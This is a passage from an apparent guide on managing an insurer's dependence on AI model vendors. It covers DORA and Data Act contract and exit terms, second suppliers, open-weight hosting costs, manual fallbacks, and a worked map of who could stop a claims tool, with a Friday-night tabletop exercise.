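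Article 30 of DORA requires every contract to cover at least the return of data, the countries where the supplier provides the service, help during incidents, and termination rights with minimum notice periods. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the supplier must also report any development that might materially affect its service, test its own contingency plans and allow an adequate transition period. The insurer must assess before signing whether the function qualifies. Releasing payments probably does, but drafting letters may not.

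DORA leaves the length of notice to the parties. For a suspension, the insurer might ask for two working days, a reason specific enough to act on, and a phone call to whoever is on duty. The vendor will object that notice gives an attacker time to finish the attack. One compromise would let the vendor block a suspected key at once but require notice before it blocks the rest of the company. That clause might have spared most of the 60-odd accounts that Anthropic cut off by mistake in April 2026.

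A version-pinning clause should name the dated version and define what counts as a change. Fable 5 came back in July with the same weights and a stricter filter, so a promise to keep the weights would not have kept the insurer's test results valid. The definition should include filters, default settings and automatic rerouting to another model. The insurer could also ask to run the old and new versions side by side for 90 days. Vendors have good reason to resist part of this, since they may need to tighten a filter overnight when someone finds a jailbreak. In those cases the insurer can accept prompt notice afterwards.

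The insurer can take some of these terms from the European Commission's *Approval of the draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025), which includes standard clauses for cloud contracts. According to the law firm BCLP, the clauses cover switching, termination and continuity, and restrict unjustified unilateral changes and unjustified limits on liability. Under DORA, financial firms and their suppliers must consider using standard clauses from public authorities, so the Commission's text is a reasonable opening offer, though a vendor can refuse it.

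The insurer needs the vendor to return its prompts, the replies, the logs and any stored documents in a format that other software can read. If it also paid the vendor to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the insurer's own letters, it can ask for those letters back but should not expect the adapted weights, because they contain the vendor's model. It is safer for the insurer to copy all its data to its own storage as it works, since a suspended account may not allow downloads.

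Some companies already ask for a clause that requires the vendor to stop a misbehaving system on request. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget that large customers don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI functions inside its product, and that they can't switch off a system that isn't on their premises. The clause is most useful for those embedded features, because the insurer can already revoke the key to its own claims tool. It should name who may call the vendor, what the vendor must stop and how quickly, and who may approve a restart. The vendor should also verify the caller, because a stranger using a copied display name once shut down someone else's agent.

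Bhargava adds that a customer with such a right needs its own rules for when and how far to use it. Without them, the customer may cripple a system it has paid for.

### Leaving a supplier in good order

DORA's Article 28 requires the insurer itself to have an exit strategy for each service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its customers. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify other suppliers or a way to bring the work in-house, and have contingency measures to keep the business going.

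The plan has to cover a decline in service quality as well as a complete failure. This requirement is sensible for an AI model, because a vendor could change the version without notice and make the claims tool unusable, even though the model still answers every request.

RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports the view of Copla, a compliance company, that "we can terminate" isn't an exit plan. Copla has a commercial interest in saying so, but the events of June support its argument. Every Fable 5 customer was free to leave Anthropic that Friday night, but that freedom was of little use to customers who had not prepared a replacement.

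The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch, with a timetable. The Act, also on EUR-Lex, caps the notice a customer must give at two months, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If the insurer gave notice on 1 March 2027, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Normal case | If a 30-day move is technically unfeasible |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period ends | 1 May | 1 May |
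| The provider completes the move | 31 May | 1 December |
| The insurer can still retrieve its data | Until at least 30 June | Until at least 31 December |

A provider that wants the longer period has to justify it within 14 working days of the request. It must keep the service running throughout the transition, which the customer may extend once for its own reasons. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from that date it may not charge for the switch.

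It is uncertain whether this timetable applies to a vendor's API. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer writing on the University of Oxford's law blog, argues that the law treats a model behind a metered API like a cloud service, but concedes that AI providers and their lawyers widely assume the opposite. The argument is plausible because the Act's rules depend on how a company provides a service, not on whether the service uses AI. Still, an insurer should write the timetable into its contract instead of waiting for a court to agree. The EU is also amending the Act. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that member states agreed their position on 21 October and that the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

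Even where the Data Act applies, it does less for a customer whom the vendor wants to drop, because its timetable starts when the customer asks to switch. DORA's transition period doesn't depend on such a request, so it may also help when the supplier ends the contract. Neither law requires a provider to hand over its trade secrets, which would include the weights of a closed model. The Data Act's ban on switching charges doesn't apply if the provider built most of the service for one customer, so a bespoke claims tool may cost more to leave than an ordinary one.

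A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, suggests that the evidence a firm gathers to switch providers under the Data Act can also support its DORA exit plan.

### Why no clause binds a government

Anthropic's contracts with its customers did not bind the US government, which was not a party to them, and no promise to customers would have protected Anthropic from prosecution if it had ignored the June order. Contracts commonly excuse a party when the law prevents it from performing, and courts are very unlikely to order a company to break the law.

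A clause can still specify what the vendor must do after an order arrives. The insurer could ask the vendor to tell it about the order as soon as the law allows, keep serving every customer the order doesn't cover, refund prepaid fees and offer another model. It could also ask the vendor to apply for a licence on its behalf. In June, that would have given a foreign customer some claim on Anthropic's help. The duty to keep serving everyone else would not have helped then, because Anthropic could not tell which customers the order covered.

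European law doesn't protect customers from a foreign government's order to cut off their service. The Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments, but a provider can stop serving a customer without handing over any data. Providers must also publish which country's law governs the infrastructure behind each service. This helps an owner map dependencies, but a server in Frankfurt would be listed as German even if an American company could switch it off.

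### What a second supplier involves

Connecting the claims tool to another model is often the easy part of switching, and the rest takes longer. Many suppliers copy the format of OpenAI's API, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows for one open-weight model, so a programmer may only have to change an address, a key and a model name.

Programmers will have adjusted the tool's standing instructions to suit one model. If the first model tended to promise payment too early, someone will have added a warning, and the second model may follow it so literally that it never mentions payment. Tests also need work, especially those that look for exact phrases the first model used. An agent's connections to other systems need more care, because models differ in how they fill in tool requests and how readily they make them. After moving an agent that can change claim records to another model, a programmer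 should test every permission again.

Someone then has to approve the switch to another model. The checklist in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* covers internal policies, promises to customers, limits on handling data, validation procedures and industry rules. An insurer that has promised policyholders to keep their letters in the EU cannot send them to a second vendor in Virginia, even if the first one fails. The firm also recommends recording when access ended and which model replaced the original.

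Nobody seems to have published a measured cost or time for moving a working system from one vendor's model to another. The Data Act's 30-day limit applies to providers and doesn't cover rewriting instructions or repeating tests. The insurer therefore has reason to ask where a consultant's confident figure came from. It can get its own figure by rehearsing the move.

### How to rehearse the change

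The insurer could start by having the second model draft replies to 300 past letters, chosen at random, and asking claims handlers to mark the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If they find no serious error, the true error rate is probably below 1%. (By the statistical rule of three, when *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.) If the insurer answers 5,000 letters a day, a 1% error rate would mean 50 bad drafts a day, so handlers would still have to read every draft. Rare and difficult letters need a separate test, because a random sample will contain few of them.

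The next step is to switch the live tool to the second model for an afternoon. Someone should record how long the switch took, how many requests the new supplier refused and how many drafts the handlers threw away. Refusals may result from the account's request limit rather than the model's quality. New accounts often have low limits, and the supplier may be slow to raise them on a day when many other customers are arriving for the same reason.

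After that, the insurer can permanently send about one letter in twenty to the second supplier. This keeps the key valid, the instructions current and the staff used to both models. The insurer should repeat the full test whenever either vendor changes its model version.

Using two American vendors protects the insurer against a false alarm at one of them, a price rise or the retirement of a model. It gives much less protection against the American government, which can send orders to both. DORA requires a financial firm to consider whether it has several important contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. Two rival vendors may well pass that test and still be subject to the same Commerce Department or rent from the same cloud provider. The owner should therefore record each supplier's name, government and cloud provider. Replacing one American vendor with a European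 one would leave one fewer American company on the list, but European authorities could then restrict both that vendor and the insurer, and the vendor's best model may be weaker.

With a second supplier, the insurer has to test everything twice, trust another company with its customers' letters, and cut off both suppliers if it ever needs to stop the tool completely. For a tool that only drafts letters, that may be more trouble than writing them by hand for a few days.

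### Running an open-weight model

An insurer that downloads an open-weight model escapes the vendor's power to retire or change it. How much further independence it gains depends on whose machines it uses:

| Who might interfere | Another company hosts the model | The insurer rents chips | The insurer owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can refuse or end an agreement with the host | Can sue over a breach of the licence | Can sue over a breach of the licence |
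| The host or cloud provider | Can drop the model or close the account | Can stop the machines | Has no power |
| A government that controls chip exports | Can limit the host's new chips | Can limit the provider's new chips | Can limit repairs and replacements |
| The insurer's own government | Can forbid the use | Can forbid the use | Can forbid the use |

Licences can be stricter than the word "open" suggests. Willison (2026) quotes a clause from the licence for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The clause applies to any company that sells access to models, or has an affiliate that does, if the group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 for "any commercial purpose". The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud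 platform that resells models exceeds it.

An insurer that runs the model only for its own staff would normally fall outside the clause. But if a sister company sold access to models, the clause, as Willison quotes it, would seem to cover the claims tool too. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which the insurer's lawyers would have to read separately.

National law is less settled. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and was relying partly on procurement bans instead. An insurer that sells policies to American agencies should check whether such a ban covers its suppliers' software. It should also expect politics to keep affecting chip supply. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions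 on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the latest tightening, in November. Chips the insurer already owns would keep working under a sales restriction, but they will eventually need replacing.

### What it costs in capability and money

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

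The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Its score matched Fable 5's, so anyone could download a rough equivalent less than six months after the June order.

Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. It compares the difference in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both estimates are averages, and the lag on a particular task can be much larger. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, lists some of Moonshot's results:

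| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer's command line | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Very hard exam questions, without tools | 39.4% | 65.8% |
| Rebuilding whole programs | 31.5% | 65.0% |

None of these tests involves answering a letter about a burst pipe. A three-month lag probably matters very little for that task, but a software team might find the last row decisive.

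Money is the bigger obstacle. According to Interconnected, the Kimi K3 package takes up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the insurer would need 20 just to hold the weights, and because these chips usually come in servers of eight, it would rent 24. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, that is about $53,000 a month. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about as many weights, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) gives Moonshot's own price for it as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned. If the insurer processed 5,000 letters a day, sending 3,000 tokens and receiving 500 for each, it would pay $55 a day, or roughly $1,700 a month. Any reasoning the model wrote before its answer would add to that, but renting the chips would still cost far more.

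Outlook Business reports that, for this reason, analysts expect few users to run Kimi K3 on their own infrastructure. The insurer has cheaper options. A much smaller open-weight model may draft letters well enough and run on a single chip, so one is worth testing before the insurer rents 24 chips. The insurer can also pay a hosting company for access to a large open-weight model. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the OpenRouter marketplace on the day Moonshot released the weights.

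For many organisations, a company that hosts open-weight models may be the most practical second supplier. If one host drops the model or closes the account, the insurer can move to another that offers the same weights, and most of its instructions and tests should still work. The insurer should rerun the tests after moving, because hosts may compress a model to save memory or configure it differently.

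A company that runs a model itself also takes over the vendor's less visible work. The insurer would need staff to fix servers at night, install security updates and screen requests for misuse.

### Nobody can recall the weights

Anthropic could apply a new filter to every Fable 5 user because every request passed through servers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do this, because anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it even after the developer releases a safer one.

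Moonshot therefore had to act before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before publishing the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to the Korean post, so the model kept most of that ability. If the remaining ability proves too dangerous, neither Moonshot nor any government can withdraw the model from everyone who has a copy.

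Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 finding that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. With a closed model, the vendor could at least have blocked the accounts used to do this.

The independence that protects the insurer also protects a criminal who downloads the same model. The insurer's copy adds almost nothing to that risk, because the criminal can download the model without it. The developer who published the weights bears much more of the responsibility. But customers who choose open models for independence give developers a reason to publish stronger ones.

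Inside the insurer, the named owner becomes the only person likely to stop the model. No vendor will notice if an employee uses it to invent claims. The owner needs logs that someone reads and a list of every machine with a copy of the weights. Without that list, the owner could shut down the main servers and miss a copy that a developer kept for testing and could use to restart the model.

### Working by hand

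Letters can still be drafted by hand after any of the withdrawals above, because this needs no model, vendor or AI chips. DORA requires contingency measures for critical functions but does not prescribe a particular kind, and a manual process is an obvious option.

The weakness of a manual fallback is capacity. If a handler needs 12 minutes to write a letter, a day's 5,000 letters take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight hours each, which the insurer is unlikely to have. But if 8% of the letters are urgent, 10 people can answer those 400 on the day they arrive while the other 4,600 wait. That may be acceptable for a day or two, but Fable 5 was unavailable for twelve working days, which would have left a backlog of about 55,000 letters. A manual fallback for a busy tool therefore needs a time limit, after which the insurer moves to another model or hires temporary staff.

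Working by hand is the right fallback when the volume is low, when the interruption will last only hours, or when an error would be serious enough that a person should handle the case anyway. It is also right when the owner has stopped the tool without knowing what went wrong. If the cause is a faulty customer record or a badly written instruction, a second model will receive the same input and may make the same mistake. If a regulator has forbidden the use itself, such as sending customers' letters to any outside model, switching vendors would repeat the breach.

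People cannot take over from an AI system when the work is too fast for them, such as checking thousands of payments a minute for fraud. The fallback might then be ordinary software with fixed rules, which would hold any payment above a certain amount until someone could look at it.

A manual process also becomes less reliable when nobody uses it. The insurer should switch the tool off for a morning every month or two, with printed templates ready and the claims records available from a system that doesn't depend on the same cloud account. Handlers who joined after the tool was introduced should take part, because they may never have written a claims letter without it.

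## A worked map for one deployment

Suppose the insurer is Irish and its claims tool uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The tool's named owner wants a map of everyone who could stop the tool, with a plan for what to do if each of them does. The insurer is fictional and the probabilities below are illustrative, but the contracts, laws and June timings are real.

### Routes, and how to find the missing ones

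The owner starts by listing the routes, because each may run through different companies. The first list has only two, the claims tool and a key that programmers use to call Anthropic directly. After a week of searching, the owner finds three more.

| Route to a model | Whose account | Where the owner found it | How the insurer can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tool, through Bedrock | Claims department's AWS account | First list | Gateway or AWS access rule |
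| Programmers' key, direct to Anthropic | Insurer's Anthropic account | First list | Revoke the key |
| Actuaries' script, through Bedrock | Actuaries' AWS account | AWS usage records | AWS access rule |
| AI summaries in a claims package | Supplier's AWS account | Supplier's legal terms | Administrator's setting, or a call to the supplier |
| Chatbot on handlers' phones | Handlers' own accounts | Asking the handlers | An instruction to stop |

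Large companies often have a separate AWS account for each department, under one management account. Anthropic asks customers to complete a form before they first use its models on Bedrock. If someone completes the form in the management account, every department's account can use the models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). At the insurer, the claims team had done this for its own project, and the actuaries could then call Claude without asking anyone. The owner therefore has to look for model requests in every account, even if the department has never mentioned AI.

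The claims package was harder to spot because the insurer bought it years ago as ordinary software, and the supplier added the AI summaries later. A supplier's legal pages are a good place to look for this. For example, Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) discloses that the company, which sells document-management software, supplies AI models through Bedrock. The document doesn't name the models, so a customer would still have to ask which ones Hyland uses.

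The owner should also ask the supplier whose account the model runs in, whether an administrator can turn it off, and what the package does when the model doesn't respond. A package that waits indefinitely for a summary could hold up a claim that doesn't need AI. If the package also uses Claude on Bedrock, it can't serve as a fallback for the claims tool, because the same two companies could stop both.

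The insurer already has some of this information because of DORA. Article 28 (EUR-Lex text) requires it to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, but that register will not include a handler's phone and may list the claims package as plain software. Article 29 is more useful because it requires the insurer to consider whether long chains of subcontractors would make a critical service hard to monitor. Anyone who asked the package's supplier about subcontractors would probably have heard about the model.

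The owner can overlook parties as well as routes to a shutdown. AWS may suspend a customer over an unpaid bill (AWS, 2026), so the insurer's accounts department could stop the claims tool by mistake. Every AWS customer also warrants that it, its bank, and anyone who owns or controls either of them are not under sanctions. The insurer could therefore breach this warranty if a sanctioned company bought its bank.

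### The map

The map has nine entries for each party, too many for one readable table, so it is split across the tables below. They cover the claims tool and all have the same rows, including a separate row for the claims package's supplier. The insurer's standby is an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Party | Legal basis | Technical lever | Trigger | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Insurer's own policy | Gateway, keys, AWS access rules | Thresholds on the duty page | The claims tool, or every route the insurer controls |
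| Anthropic | Its terms for Claude on Bedrock | A request to AWS | Suspected misuse, legal bar, higher costs, loss of a supplier | One customer, or a model for everyone |
| AWS | Customer agreement | Control of accounts and models | Security risk, breach, unpaid bill, government request | Possibly the whole account, with its records |
| Package supplier | Its contract with the insurer | Its own AWS account | A product decision, or its own trouble with AWS | AI summaries only |
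| US Commerce Department | Export law, though lawyers dispute its reach | None; it orders Anthropic | A national security concern | Foreign users, or everyone |
| Central Bank of Ireland | DORA, Article 42 | None; it orders the insurer | A risk at a critical provider that nobody has fixed | The insurer's use of that provider |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | EU data protection law | None; it orders the insurer or a supplier | Unlawful use of personal data | The processing it names |
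| AI Act authorities | EU AI Act | None; they usually order the vendor | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk | Customers in the EU |

| Party | Notice to the insurer | Time to effect | Appeal | Fallback | Who inside should hear first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | None needed | 80 minutes in the last drill | The owner's manager | Drafting by hand | Claims handlers |
| Anthropic | "Reasonable efforts", no minimum | Assume hours | Up to 45 days of talks, then arbitration in Dublin | OpenAI model on Azure | Person on duty |
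| AWS | An email, which counts once AWS sends it | At once | AWS support, then a court | OpenAI model on Azure | Person on duty |
| Package supplier | Assume none until the contract says otherwise | Unknown; ask | Under the contract | The package without summaries | Head of claims |
| US Commerce Department | None | About four hours in June | Only Anthropic can apply for a licence | An older Claude model if the order spares it, otherwise by hand | Person on duty, then the lawyer |
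| Central Bank of Ireland | A warning that a decision may follow within 60 days | A date that allows time to leave | Irish appeal procedure | OpenAI model on Azure | Board and compliance |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Possibly none | At once if urgent | Irish courts | By hand | Data protection officer |
| AI Act authorities | None; the vendor normally gets ten working days to respond | Up to 15 working days after an order | Mostly the vendor's | OpenAI model on Azure | Compliance |

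Proposed laws, such as the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, belong on a separate list until they pass.

### Entries that are easy to get wrong

Anthropic stays on the map when the insurer buys Claude through AWS. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* describes Claude models as "sold by Anthropic" and reproduces Anthropic's terms, with the same suspension clause that direct customers accept. But AWS hosts and manages Bedrock, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state. Anthropic therefore has a right to suspend the insurer, while AWS has the means to do so. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, so switching to one would remove Anthropic from the map but leave the insurer just as dependent on AWS.

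European customers sign with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law. This makes a dispute more convenient for this insurer, since arbitration would take place in Dublin. But contracting with the Irish company didn't protect European customers from the American order in June. The 45 days of talks before arbitration are also more than twice as long as the June suspension.

AWS can end its agreement with the insurer immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". Because a request is enough, an official might not need to issue anything that a court could review. Customers normally get 30 days to retrieve their data after an agreement ends, but not if AWS ends it for this reason. The owner should plan for the possibility that the insurer loses its claims records on the same day as the model.

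An email from AWS counts as received when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email". The address on the account should therefore be a shared mailbox that triggers a call to the duty phone. The insurer cannot give AWS formal notice by email and must use fax, courier, registered post or personal delivery. A fax takes effect one business day after it is sent.

The map needs separate retirement dates for each route. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives six months' notice for most models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and 45 days for the rest. For models launched before then, the older edition promised at least 12 months on Bedrock. Anthropic's own minimum is 60 days. AWS's customer agreement also promises 12 months' notice before AWS discontinues a "material functionality", but AWS evidently doesn't count every model as one, since some get only 45 days. The owner should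 therefore record the date for the exact model and omit the customer agreement's 12 months.

The four-hour figure in the Commerce Department's row comes from one event. Anthropic received the June order at 10:21pm Irish time, and AWS posted its notice at 2:26am, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Pingoru lists the incident under Bedrock in northern Virginia, although AWS was revoking access in all regions. An Irish customer who had set alerts only for European regions could have missed the notice.

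The Central Bank's row is the least likely to matter soon. EU authorities have designated some technology companies as critical to finance, and the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA* points out that regulators can force a financial firm to stop using one of them. DORA makes this a last resort. The regulator must first warn the insurer, consider whether stopping would itself endanger the business, and give it time to leave the provider. The decision may come at any point within the 60 days shown in the table, so they are not a guaranteed notice period.

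### The chance of losing the tool

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that the vendor interrupts the service, a 2% chance that the cloud provider does and a 3% chance that a government does. These figures are guesses. The government figure is especially uncertain because the June order was, according to Greenberg Traurig, the first known American use of export controls of its kind, and it is hard to estimate a yearly chance from one event.

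With one supplier, the tool runs all year only if none of the three interrupts it. The probability of that is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.856, which leaves a 14.4% chance of an interruption.

The standby, a second vendor on a second cloud, has the same chances of interruption. If all the risks were independent, the probability that both suppliers are interrupted in the same year would be 0.144 × 0.144, or 2.1%.

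Both vendors are American, so the two suppliers' failures are not independent. Suppose instead that the 3% is the chance of a single order that stops both. In the remaining 97% of cases, each supplier can still fail because of its vendor or its cloud, with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.118, and both fail with probability 0.118 × 0.118 = 0.014. The total chance that both fail is therefore 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.014, or 4.4%.

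The switch to the standby may also fail, perhaps because of an expired key or a low request limit. If the switch works 80% of the time, the standby is running and reachable with probability 0.882 × 0.80 = 0.706. Without a government order, the insurer loses the tool with probability 0.118 × (1 − 0.706) = 0.035. The total probability of losing the tool becomes 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.035, or about 6.4%.

Multiplying each result by 18 days, roughly the length of the June suspension, gives the expected loss per year:

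| Arrangement | Chance of losing the tool in a year | Expected days lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 14.4% | 2.6 |
| Two suppliers, all risks independent | 2.1% | 0.4 |
| Two suppliers, one order stops both | 4.4% | 0.8 |
| The same, and the switch works 80% of the time | 6.4% | 1.1 |

The figures for two suppliers are upper estimates, because interruptions in the same year may not overlap. If Anthropic suspends the insurer in March and Azure fails in October, the insurer can switch each time and lose nothing. Two 18-day interruptions that begin on random days of the year overlap about 10% of the time. Allowing for this cuts the 2.1% to about 0.2%, but the 6.4% only to about 5.4%. The larger figure falls less because it also includes government orders that stop both suppliers at once and failed switches, which cause an outage even when the interruptions don't overlap.

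These figures are upper estimates only if the owner has found every shared dependency. If both vendors rented the same data centre, for example, the real figure could be higher.

The 2.6 lost days a year are an average. With one supplier, the insurer would lose 18 days about once in seven years and none in the other years. The average is still useful for a budget. The standby saves about 1.5 days a year, so if a day of working by hand costs an extra €20,000, the standby is worth about €30,000 a year. An insurer that would pay more presumably fears the single bad year, which is reasonable if 18 days without the tool would do lasting damage.

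The owner can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. Rehearsing the switch until it works 95% of the time would lower the 6.4% to 4.9%. Replacing the standby with one that the American government can't reach would lower it to 4.6%, even if the switch were no more reliable than it is now. The two gains are nearly equal, and rehearsal is probably much cheaper.

### The chance of stopping it

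Suppose the owner orders every use of AI models at the insurer to stop, and each of the five routes has a 95% chance of closing. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five close is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one order in four would leave at least one route open.

To be 95% sure of closing all five routes, the insurer would need to be about 99% sure of closing each one. That may be realistic for a key or an access rule, but not for the phones. If handlers put their phones away only 20% of the time and the other four routes stay at 95%, the chance of a complete stop falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or 16%. The standby supplier adds a sixth route, which lowers the original 77% chance to 74%.

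The routes may not be independent either. If the same operator has to close all of them and is asleep, they all stay open. The owner can get better figures than these by running stop drills and counting how often each route closed.

### An order at 5pm on a Friday

The owner can test the map in a two-hour exercise with the people named on it. A facilitator announces events, and the participants explain what they would do, using only phone numbers and documents they could reach without the AWS account.

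The order arrives at 5pm in Washington, which is 10pm in Ireland. It bars foreigners from the Claude model that the claims tool uses.

| Irish time | What the facilitator announces | What the players must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 22:00 | Nothing; the facilitator starts a clock | – |
| Saturday 02:05 | AWS posts a notice under its Virginia region, and the claims tool returns errors | Who wakes up, and what wakes them? |
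| Saturday 02:30 | The claims package has switched itself to an older model | May it carry on? |
| Saturday 10:00 | A journalist asks whether customers' claims are safe | Who answers? |
| Saturday 11:00 | The Azure account refuses most requests because its limit is too low | Who can get it raised at a weekend? |
| Sunday 18:00 | A second order covers the OpenAI model | Which letters will staff write by hand on Monday? |
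| Monday 09:00 | The Central Bank asks what happened | Was this a major incident, and who reports it? |
| Thursday 09:00 | Claude returns, but only through American data centres | Who may restart the tool? |

The facilitator should record how many minutes pass before someone with authority to switch suppliers knows about the problem. If participants conclude at 02:05 that nobody would notice until Monday, the exercise has already been worthwhile.

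The question Notion's customers faced in June also applies to the package's older model. A sensible default is to turn the summaries off until someone has checked a sample, since handlers can read the letters themselves.

Including the journalist is realistic, because Reuters' item on AWS's notice, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, is dated the same day as the June order. DORA requires the insurer to assign at least one person to deal with the public and the media about incidents, and the map should include that person's number.

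On Monday, the players have to apply DORA's tests for a major incident, which include how many customers it affected, how long it lasted and how critical the service was. A weekend without drafted letters may well not qualify, but the players should write down their reasons. DORA also requires the insurer to keep accessible records of what it did before and during a disruption that activates its continuity plans.

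Thursday's announcement resembles what happened on 1 July. Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* reports that only one setting worked, and it sent requests only to three American regions. Even though AWS had restored the model, an insurer that has promised to keep its customers' letters in the EU would still have to wait.

DORA requires the insurer to test its continuity plans at least once a year, and those tests must include switching to backup systems. A tabletop discussion is therefore not enough, and the insurer still has to rehearse the move with real letters. Regulators had this scenario in mind, since DORA's Article 15 required them to write testing standards that consider, where relevant, political risks in a supplier's home country.

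### How an auditor can reject a bad map

DORA requires regular internal audits of how an insurer manages technology risk, by people with enough expertise and independence. The owner therefore shouldn't audit the map. An auditor should send it back if any of these is true:

- A month's invoices, AWS usage records or staff expenses show a route that isn't on it.
- The auditor picks three pieces of bought software, and the owner can't say whether each has a model inside.
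- A party has a legal right to stop the tool but no technical lever, and the owner hasn't written down who would act for it.
- An entry for who hears first names a department instead of a person and a deputy, or nobody answers when the auditor rings the number at night.
- A time to effect has no date and no source, such as a drill, a contract or a past event.
- A notice period leaves out its exceptions, as "12 months" would for AWS.
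- The fallback depends on the party that has just stopped the tool. The auditor can check this by listing the fallback's own vendor, cloud provider and governments beside each row.
- An appeal that only the vendor can make appears as the insurer's own.
- The owner has multiplied the risks of two suppliers as if they were independent, although one government can stop both.
- Nobody has reviewed the map in the past year, or since the insurer last added a supplier or a route.
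- The only copy is in the AWS account.

The owner can correct a wrong phone number in a minute, but if the auditor finds a missing route, the owner should search again from the beginning, because the first search may have missed others for the same reason. The owner also has to recalculate the chance of a complete stop, because the earlier estimate left out that route and was too high.
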